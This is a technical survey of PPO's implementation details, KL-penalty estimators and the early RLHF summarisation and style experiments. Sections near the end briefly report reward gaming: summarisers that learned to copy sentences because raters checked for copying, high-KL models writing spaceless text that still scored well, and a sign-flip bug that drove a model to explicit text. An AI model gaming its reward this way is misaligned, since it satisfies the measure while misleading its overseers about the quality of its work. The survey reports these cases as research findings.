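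OpenAI released its PPO code with the paper in July 2017 and kept revising it until January 2020. In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Shengyi Huang and colleagues trace how the revisions changed the results. PPO's score on the Atari game Breakout was 275 in the original paper, 114 in OpenAI's benchmark of October 2018, and 409 with the final code. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two popular libraries that follow the final version closely, reach about 400. Another library, RLlib, reported 201 after two and a half times as much training. When a paper compares a new method with PPO, the strength of the baseline may therefore depend on whose code it used.

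Researchers also used PPO in much larger projects. Tan and colleagues cite successes such as a robot hand that manipulates objects and OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. Each action in Dota 2 combined four choices, with up to 1.8 million possible combinations. OpenAI Five treated the four choices as independent, so its policy needed only about 300 probabilities (30 + 4 + 189 + 81) instead of one for every combination. It also ruled out actions that were impossible at that point in the game. Nicolas Heess and colleagues used the KL-penalty version of PPO to teach simulated robots to move around.

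In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Schulman agreed that people were still using PPO in more or less its original form. When he checks a training run, he looks at how many samples get clipped, how far each update moves the policy in KL divergence, and how well the critic predicts returns.

### Nine additions in the code

Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's PPO code with the paper. They found nine additions that the paper left out or barely described, and that the TRPO programs used for comparison lacked:

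1. Value clipping limits how far the critic's predictions can usefully move in one round.
2. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
3. Orthogonal initialisation gives each layer starting weights that form vectors at right angles, with a scale that differs between layers.
4. Learning-rate annealing makes the training steps smaller as the run goes on.
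5. Reward clipping caps very large rewards, usually at 5 or 10 in either direction.
6. Observation normalisation gives every input a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
7. Observation clipping caps extreme inputs, usually at 10 in either direction.
8. The networks use the S-shaped tanh function between layers.
9. Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient if its overall length exceeds a limit of 0.5.

Most of these are common tricks for training neural networks, but value clipping is peculiar to PPO. It replaces the critic's squared error with

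$$\max\left[\left(V - V^{\text{targ}}\right)^2,\ \left(\operatorname{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the round. Suppose that prediction was 5, the target is 8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 5.2, the larger term stays at 7.84 even as the prediction gets closer to 8, so the gradient is zero and the critic has no reason to continue. This would make learning very slow if returns were in the thousands, and less so after reward scaling.

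Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test the first four additions in all 16 combinations of on and off. They did this on Walker2d and on Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot. For each combination they tried several learning rates with five seeds each, and kept the results from the best rate. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each made a large difference, and the highest scores needed all three. They found no evidence that value clipping helped.

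### Clipping against TRPO's update

Engstrom and colleagues next separated the effect of the additions from that of PPO's policy update. They ran PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, and PPO with the additions but without clipping.

| Policy update | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
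| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Earlier comparisons had in effect been between the first row and the fourth, where PPO scores 220 to 501 points higher on every task. Without the additions, PPO leads by only 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and it trails by 56 on Walker2d. The additions raise scores by 132 to 557 points, depending on the task and the algorithm.

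These figures support the researchers' main conclusion, that the additions account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. Their further claim, that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much once the additions are the same, goes too far. With the additions, PPO scores 242 points more than TRPO on Walker2d and 224 fewer on Humanoid, and the 95% intervals don't overlap in either case. TRPO did have an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers searched for the combination of additions that suited it best but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO.

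PPO without clipping, also tuned separately, scored about the same as ordinary PPO on Humanoid and slightly lower on Hopper. It scored 425 points lower on Walker2d, so clipping may still matter on some tasks.

PPO worked without clipping in the 2020 experiment, which is surprising given its score of −0.39 in 2017. The learning rate is probably part of the explanation. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and left the other settings alone, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings and ended up with learning rates at least five times smaller than PPO's. Smaller steps help keep the new policy close to the old one, as clipping does. The 2020 experiment also left out Half-Cheetah, the task responsible for the negative score in 2017.

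Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the updates moved the policy on Humanoid. PPO's largest probability ratios were consistently above the limit of 1.2, with or without the additions, but the average KL divergence stayed below 0.07 nats, the limit they had set for TRPO. Without the additions, the divergence rose during training. With them, it peaked about halfway through and then fell, perhaps because annealing shrank the steps. PPO with good settings therefore kept the policy's average movement small, but this depended on the optimiser and its learning rate as well as on the clipped objective.

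### A study of 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested more than 50 design choices on five robot tasks. They grouped related choices and varied those in each group together at random, because the best setting for one choice can depend on another. The best learning rate, for instance, may depend on the size of the minibatches. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of agents that used it, which is roughly the score a user could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other choices in its group.

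PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on Half-Cheetah. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which corrects for slightly outdated data, did worst on every task. They were the only objectives tested that don't restrain the policy in some way. The study didn't include TRPO, so it doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that an algorithm that reuses its data needs some restraint on the policy, and that clipping is a good choice but not the only one.

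The biggest surprise was how much the initial policy mattered. Making the last layer's initial weights 100 times smaller, a setting papers rarely mention, raised scores on Humanoid by 66%. With such small weights, the robot's first actions are centred on zero whatever it observes.

Some other results also bear on PPO's standard code:

- Normalising the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper.
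- Value clipping made performance worse at every threshold tried.
- Recomputing the advantages before each pass over the data worked better than computing them once per round, even though the critic has by then started to fit the batch.
- Separate networks for the policy and the critic did better than a shared one on four of the five tasks. This weakens one of the original arguments for PPO over TRPO, which was that PPO allows sharing.

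The two studies disagree about annealing. Engstrom and colleagues found it necessary for the best results, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found only small gains, apart from a 15% gain on the four-legged Ant. They differ possibly because Engstrom and colleagues looked at final rewards, while the larger study averaged performance over the whole run. Annealing has most of its effect late in training, so an average would partly hide it.

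Both studies used only robot tasks. The ICLR Blog Track post also covers Atari, where the standard code reduces every reward to its sign and treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. The post lists 37 details, of which 13 apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to robots and six to special kinds of network and action. Some are obscure but important. In informal tests, leaving out the division of pixel values by 255 made the KL divergence explode at the first update. Huang and colleagues rewrote PPO from scratch with all these details and closely matched the scores of OpenAI's code.

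### The case for PPO

PPO can be a good choice even if clipping isn't the main source of its high scores. Huang and colleagues argue in the ICLR Blog Track post that clipping performs about as well as TRPO's update and needs less computation. PPO also runs quickly on many copies of a simulator at once. In Google's Brax simulator, it can train robots in about a minute, with 2,048 copies running for 20 steps per round. Huang and colleagues' own program learned Pong in five minutes on a single machine.

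PPO also seems fairly easy to tune. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose each objective's settings at random, which favours objectives that tolerate imperfect settings, and PPO performed best. Clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks. When they gave each objective its best settings, PPO still performed best on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks.

The complete PPO program, with its 37 implementation details, isn't simple, but most of those details have nothing to do with clipping, and TRPO benefited from the additions too. A more serious problem is that the robot tasks may be too easy to show differences between good algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues cite two studies in which fairly basic random search matched PPO and TRPO on many of these tasks.

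### Heavier tuning and deeper networks

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested whether a simple change could improve PPO that had already been thoroughly tuned. They tuned 11 settings separately for each of 14 tasks, training 2,400 agents per task. They then multiplied the total change in the weights from each round of PPO by a constant. A constant of 1 gives ordinary PPO, while 1.6 moves the policy 60% further in the same direction, possibly well beyond the clip range.

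With 64 new seeds per task, the change improved scores by 5–10% on simulated robots and on a varied set of puzzles and planning problems, but made no difference on simplified Atari games. The best constant ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 across tasks, and using one constant for a whole group of tasks brought no significant gain. PPO's usual step size is evidently not the best for every task, but this kind of change can improve well-tuned PPO only modestly.

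A 2025 experiment found that PPO had a much larger weakness when the policy network was deeper. Xie and colleagues compared PPO with their own objective, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which pulls ratios back when they pass the limit, using six robot tasks and five seeds. With three-layer policy networks, each method scored higher on three tasks. With seven layers, PPO's scores fell on all six tasks, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003, and SPO scored higher on every task.

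PPO's probability ratios also moved far outside their usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Xie and colleagues calculated the ratios' average distance from 1 in each batch and recorded the largest value, which would be at most 0.2 if every ratio stayed within those limits. With seven-layer networks, it was between 113 and 4,019 for PPO and always below 0.2 for SPO. Even with three layers, it exceeded 2,500 for PPO on two tasks. PPO therefore does not guarantee the small average movement that Engstrom and colleagues measured using carefully tuned networks with two hidden layers.

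Xie and colleagues didn't change the learning rate or other settings when they added layers, so PPO might have trained the deeper networks successfully if they had retuned it. But Schulman and colleagues had wanted an algorithm that suited large models and didn't need retuning for each problem, and PPO didn't meet that goal on these tasks.

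## How PPO is applied to a language model

When Ziegler and colleagues first trained a language model with PPO and a learned reward in 2019, they hardly changed the algorithm. But they needed a way to turn one judgement of a finished text into rewards for its tokens, and a way to stop the model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model scored highly.

### From prompt to update

Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The model writes a response to each one, stopping when it produces an end-of-text token, and the program records the probability of every token. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, and PPO calculates the advantages and updates the model. Ziegler and colleagues took only four gradient steps per batch.

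The reward combines the score with a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum and each token can carry its own share:

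$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens already written. The last token also receives the score $r(x,y)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes this as the usual arrangement.

If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the model chooses a token that has a probability of 40% under the model and 20% under the reference model, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the model chooses a token that training has made less likely, the penalty is negative, which amounts to a small bonus. The bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average, because KL divergence is never negative.

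The reward model learned to score only finished text, so its score is not valid for a response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token. When Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation system from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), they gave such responses a fixed score of −1 (*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, 2024). This encourages the language model to finish in time, as long as its finished responses usually score above −1.

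### Two different limits

PPO's clipping restrains the change in each update, and the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the starting model. If ten batches in a row each raise a token's probability by 20%, every update is within the usual clip range, yet the token ends up 6.2 times as likely as at the start. The KL penalty for this token grows with each update and, with $\beta$ at 0.05, reaches 0.09. The penalty does little, however, to prevent a single overly large update.

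The notation can be confusing, because the KL-penalty variant of PPO also has a weight called $\beta$, which does the job of clipping.

Developers can also limit the total drift by stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty instead often makes little difference.

### Where the penalty came from and what it does

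The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a given policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on existing melodies, kept a fixed copy, and then trained the network further with rewards for following music theory. The simplest way to preserve what the network had learned was to add each note's log-probability under the fixed copy to the reward. But the best policy for that reward always picks the same note in the same situation. Subtracting the note's log-probability under the network being trained prevents this, and the two terms together form the KL penalty.

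Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to train chatbots on signs of approval, such as the sentiment of people's replies and the conversation's length. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* explains that the penalty's first term rewards words that are likely under the original model, while the second works like an entropy bonus and keeps the chatbot from repeating a few dull replies. Both projects used forms of Q-learning, and Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to PPO.

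In their experiments, the penalty also kept the text coherent. The raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so their comparisons gave little information about whether it made sense or stayed on topic, and the penalty was needed to keep it coherent and relevant.

The KL penalty is also meant to keep the model's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained to score. It discourages the model from drifting away from them but doesn't prevent it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with small models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the models wrote summaries with no spaces between the words. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats lowers the reward by only 4.25 points, and the reward model's score rose by more than that. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the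 time.

### The best possible policy

The policy that maximises the combined reward has a simple formula. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

We can write $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and bring it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

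The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses to show that $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

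Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal chances, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, their weights are $e^2$ = 7.4 and 1, so the best policy gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats and the objective is 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.72. Always giving the better response would raise the expected reward to 1, but the larger KL penalty would lower the objective to 0.65. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights are about 22,000 and 1, and the best policy gives the better response almost 100% of the time.

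The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the better response had begun at 1%, the best policy would give it only 7% with $\beta$ at 0.5, but over 99% with $\beta$ at 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any $\beta$.

PPO moves towards this optimum but may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap with a small model and a known reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, PPO earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and does not use reinforcement learning.

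### The optimum as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training brings the model closer to the posterior, a procedure that statisticians call variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about the method. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, training on reward alone makes text repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by moving the model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward. Korbak and colleagues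 conclude that training with the penalty works because it also matches a distribution. They concede that variety matters less in tasks such as summarisation, where people may only want the best output.

The equivalence is exact, so both readings lead to the same optimal policy. The Bayesian reading helps distinguish a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to it. PPO's shortfall in Ziegler's test is a failure of approximation.

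The Bayesian view is less convincing about $\beta$. If the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving one response rather than another by the odds that a person prefers it. If $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the model's odds by the 20th power of the preference odds, as if 20 people had independently made the same judgement. Bayes' rule doesn't justify counting the evidence 20 times, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

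### Four networks, and credit for single tokens

The full set-up has four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model (which usually stays frozen while PPO runs) and the critic.

Huang and colleagues' largest models have 6.9 billion parameters each. Storing all four models at that size takes about 55 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, and training needs much more memory for gradients and the optimiser's records. Huang and colleagues saved space on the graphics processors by moving the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory.

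Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network because, when the two shared weights, the critic's early updates partly destroyed what the language model had learned. They started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score good summaries above bad ones. But the copy's outputs on unfinished text are a poor starting point, because the reward model's training corrects only the output at the final token. For one summary that scored 0.65, Huang and colleagues show outputs of around −4 to −7 at most earlier tokens. The critic has to learn sensible values for these positions during PPO.

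Once the critic has learned to predict the final score, it can assign credit to single tokens. Suppose the model is summarising a post about a woman's move to Leeds, and after "She moved to" the critic predicts a final score of 2. If the model writes "Leeds", the prediction rises to 2.4, and if it writes "London", the prediction falls to 0.5. Leaving out the small KL penalty, the one-step advantages are +0.4 and −1.5. PPO can therefore discourage the wrong word specifically, even though the reward model scores only the whole summary. Huang and colleagues describe the trained critic as acting like a reward model for each token.

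A critic that predicted the same value at every token would be far less helpful, because all the information would arrive at the last token. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a token 50 steps earlier would receive only 8% of it.

Huang and colleagues also switch off dropout, which would disturb both the KL penalty and PPO's ratios.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

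$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, $\beta$ takes about 35 updates to double. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. Summarisation used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

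### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, and even summing over the whole vocabulary at each token takes a lot of memory. Programs therefore estimate it from the tokens that the model actually chose. If $u$ is a chosen token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the three common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

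$K_1$ is the penalty used so far. In the yes-or-no example from the background section, where "yes" went from 50% to 90%, $K_1$ is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no". Its average is 0.37, which is the true divergence. $K_3$ also averages 0.37 but is never negative, and it usually varies less between samples, though not in this example. $K_2$ averages 0.29, so it is biased.

According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the RLHF code of the AlpacaFarm project replaces negative values of the estimator $K_1$ with zero to reduce noise. In the yes-or-no example, this small change would raise the average from 0.37 to 0.53.

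An accurate estimate can still produce the wrong training signal. Early PPO systems subtract the estimate from the reward, as a plain number. GRPO, which has no critic, popularised adding it to the loss, where software differentiates it directly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this usually gives the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each response and through how often each response occurs. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first. The correct gradient is

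$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

$K_1$ in the reward produces exactly this. In the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. $K_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, although its value is biased. $K_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which also pulls the model towards the reference model but leads to a different optimum. For the two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal probabilities are 81% and 19% instead of 88% and 12% when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the worse response keeps almost 5%.

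In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the practical effects by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
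| $K_3$ | Loss | Reversed divergence | Stable |

The collapse is understandable, because $K_3$ in the reward adds a term that makes the reference model's favoured tokens less likely, which is the opposite of a penalty's purpose. Of the two stable versions, $K_1$ in the reward did better on every test. With $\beta$ at 0.05, its average relative gain for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

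These results favour the arrangement Ziegler and colleagues used from the start, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the same $\beta$ doesn't give both versions the same strength of penalty. In the two-response example, $K_3$ in the loss holds the model closer to the reference. Shah and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave better scores with either version, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker penalty. They also used a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, and no human preferences.

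Tang and Munos describe a second error. Each token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the penalties on those tokens, but programs that add up a separate KL loss for each token don't account for this effect. Putting the penalties in the reward avoids the problem, since each token's return includes all later penalties.

Researchers have since proposed several corrections. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $K_3$ with the gradient of $K_2$, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives new loss functions. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found another problem with $K_3$ in the loss. It caused sudden spikes in the gradient in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, and training was stable only with $K_2$.

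Even $K_1$ in the reward is exactly right only for the first step on a batch, because PPO then keeps the penalties fixed while the policy changes. The mismatch is larger when training uses responses from much older copies of the model, as many large systems do to save time. None of the four versions in the table is then exact, but Shah and colleagues found that the two stable ones still prevented breakdowns that occurred without a penalty. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call PPO's treatment of the KL constraint "ad-hoc" and derive a method that learns token values with the penalty built in. The method is equivalent, in a certain sense, to a version of PPO, and it optimised the combined reward about as well as PPO did.

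## Experiments on text style and summaries

Before 2019, most researchers who applied reinforcement learning to text used rewards that a program could calculate. For summaries, the usual choice was ROUGE, which counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Experiments with human judgements were rarer. Ziegler and colleagues mention Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, who learned a reward for translation from human ratings in 2018, and Sanghyun Yi and colleagues, who learned one for a chatbot in 2019 but adapted that reward to allow supervised training.

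The study closest to OpenAI's came out in the same month. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first checked ROUGE against crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good were not good according to the workers. The researchers then paired up the five summaries of each article, treated the higher-rated one in each pair as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. About 56% of the reward model's picks were good, compared with 40% of ROUGE's, and unlike ROUGE, it didn't need a human-written summary for comparison. Training the same network to predict the ratings directly worked slightly less well.

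They tried this reward in two existing summarisers, neither of which used PPO. One selects sentences and rewrites them. When the learned reward replaced ROUGE, this summariser's ROUGE scores fell, but three people who rated summaries of 20 articles gave the new version the higher rating on 75% of them and the old version on 15%. The other summariser copies whole sentences, and it beat two strong summarisers on a test of 30 articles. Its reward also included a small bonus for using an article's first three sentences, so the result can't be credited to the learned reward alone. Both tests are tiny, but the first is better evidence for the learned reward because little else changed.

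### Why PPO?

Ziegler and colleagues took their PPO implementation from Baselines, an OpenAI library. Neither they nor Stiennon and colleagues explain why they chose PPO over TRPO or A2C, the algorithms used in the 2017 preference experiments.

In his interview on TalkRL, Schulman explained only why an algorithm that learns from the policy's own new outputs is good enough for this work. His reasons were that each prompt gets one response and one reward, the reward model gives that reward instead of a person, and a pretrained language model needs only small changes. He expected that a conversation with a reward only at the end might need a different method. All of this would apply equally to TRPO and A2C.

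Convenience probably played a part in the choice of PPO, since the code was at hand. In the 2019 experiments the policy and the critic also shared one network, an arrangement that PPO's inventors considered incompatible with TRPO. A2C had done much worse than PPO in PPO's original tests on Atari games.

### Cheerful and descriptive text

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 further on a collection of books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 24. Raters hired through the company Scale AI chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in a second task, the most "vividly descriptive".

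In a test on 1,024 excerpts, three raters per excerpt compared models trained on 5,000 human choices with the original model. A majority preferred the trained model 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for descriptive text. Models trained on 20,000 choices did no better than those trained on 5,000.

The researchers also trained a model using rewards from a classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. This is good evidence that human choices were worth collecting, though a classifier of product reviews is a rather poor measure of happiness in fiction.

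On the style tasks, a reward model trained only on comparisons of the original model's text worked as well as one that the researchers kept updating with new comparisons, whereas the Atari agents had needed continued feedback. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because these tasks need so little data. The KL penalty probably also helped by keeping the policy close to the text that people had judged.

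### Summaries that copied

Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for summarising posts on the discussion site Reddit and another 60,000 for summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They compared each resulting model with several alternatives, again using 1,024 texts and three raters per text. The table shows how often raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices.

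| Alternative | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation first, then the same reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size shouldn't beat human writers 96% of the time, and the last row suggests that it did so by copying. It had become what the researchers call a "smart copier", taking 71% of its sentences straight from the post on Reddit and 98% straight from the article on news, although nothing in the network's design encouraged copying.

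Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. The imitation model was accurate on only 8 and 19. It paraphrased, but often swapped names or ran unrelated sentences together. Adding reinforcement learning to the imitation model raised these counts to 11 and 20, and the resulting model copied far less than the copying model (6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news).

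Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the copying. This explains why the model copied, but not why raters preferred its copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters just checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, which is a quick way to confirm accuracy.

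The model was selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned this from the reward model.

### Trouble with raters and with live collection

Researchers and raters often disagreed about which of four outputs was best. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different rates of agreement, all between 38% and 46%, while guessing would give 25%. Two researchers agreed with each other about 61% of the time. The disagreement is partly due to the task, since a rater may have to choose between a summary that leaves something out and one that gets a name wrong.

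An earlier version of the experiment asked raters to score outputs from 1 to 10. Their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

The researchers collected choices while the model was training, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They scheduled three quarters of the choices made during the run for its first half. Collecting choices during training seemed to help with summaries. Raters preferred the resulting model to one trained only on choices collected beforehand, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) These figures come from single runs, and on Reddit the model trained on 60,000 choices also lost to one trained on 30,000, so chance may account for much of the gap.

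Live collection also made it harder to catch bad raters. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which its trusted raters had agreed, but these showed text from the original model, so raters could tell them apart from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The system was also hard to debug, because an error in any part broke the whole run.

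In one run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model continued to write natural English while being trained to produce the text that raters would like least. Because raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt a run, as Toyota does for workers on its assembly lines.

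### What raters' preferences can prove

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters whose choices trained it. If the model wins, the reward model has learned to predict those raters' choices and PPO has found text they like, but their preferences may still be poor. For example, if they favour copied sentences, training teaches the model to copy, and the same bias then raises its score in the final test. Taking the majority vote of three raters removes random errors but not a bias that all three share.

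The researchers' separate count of factual errors suggests that raters had good reason to reject the imitation model's summaries, since most of those it wrote for Reddit posts were inaccurate. The raters' low opinion of human-written summaries is harder to defend.

Stiennon and colleagues later found that their raters, who also preferred a news article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, were mostly right. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements. In the 20 cases where the preference was strong, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from the news websites, often written for someone who had already read the headline.

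For Reddit posts, Ziegler's raters preferred the first three sentences to the author's own summary 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon's raters judged such copied openings poor. The two teams filtered the posts differently, but a gap this large suggests that their raters used different standards.

### Batches and trained raters

Stiennon and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2019 experiments, changed how they collected the data. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a policy, and then prepared the next batch. In total they collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post instead of four.

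The researchers also supervised the raters closely. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so they had less reason to rush. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest raters.

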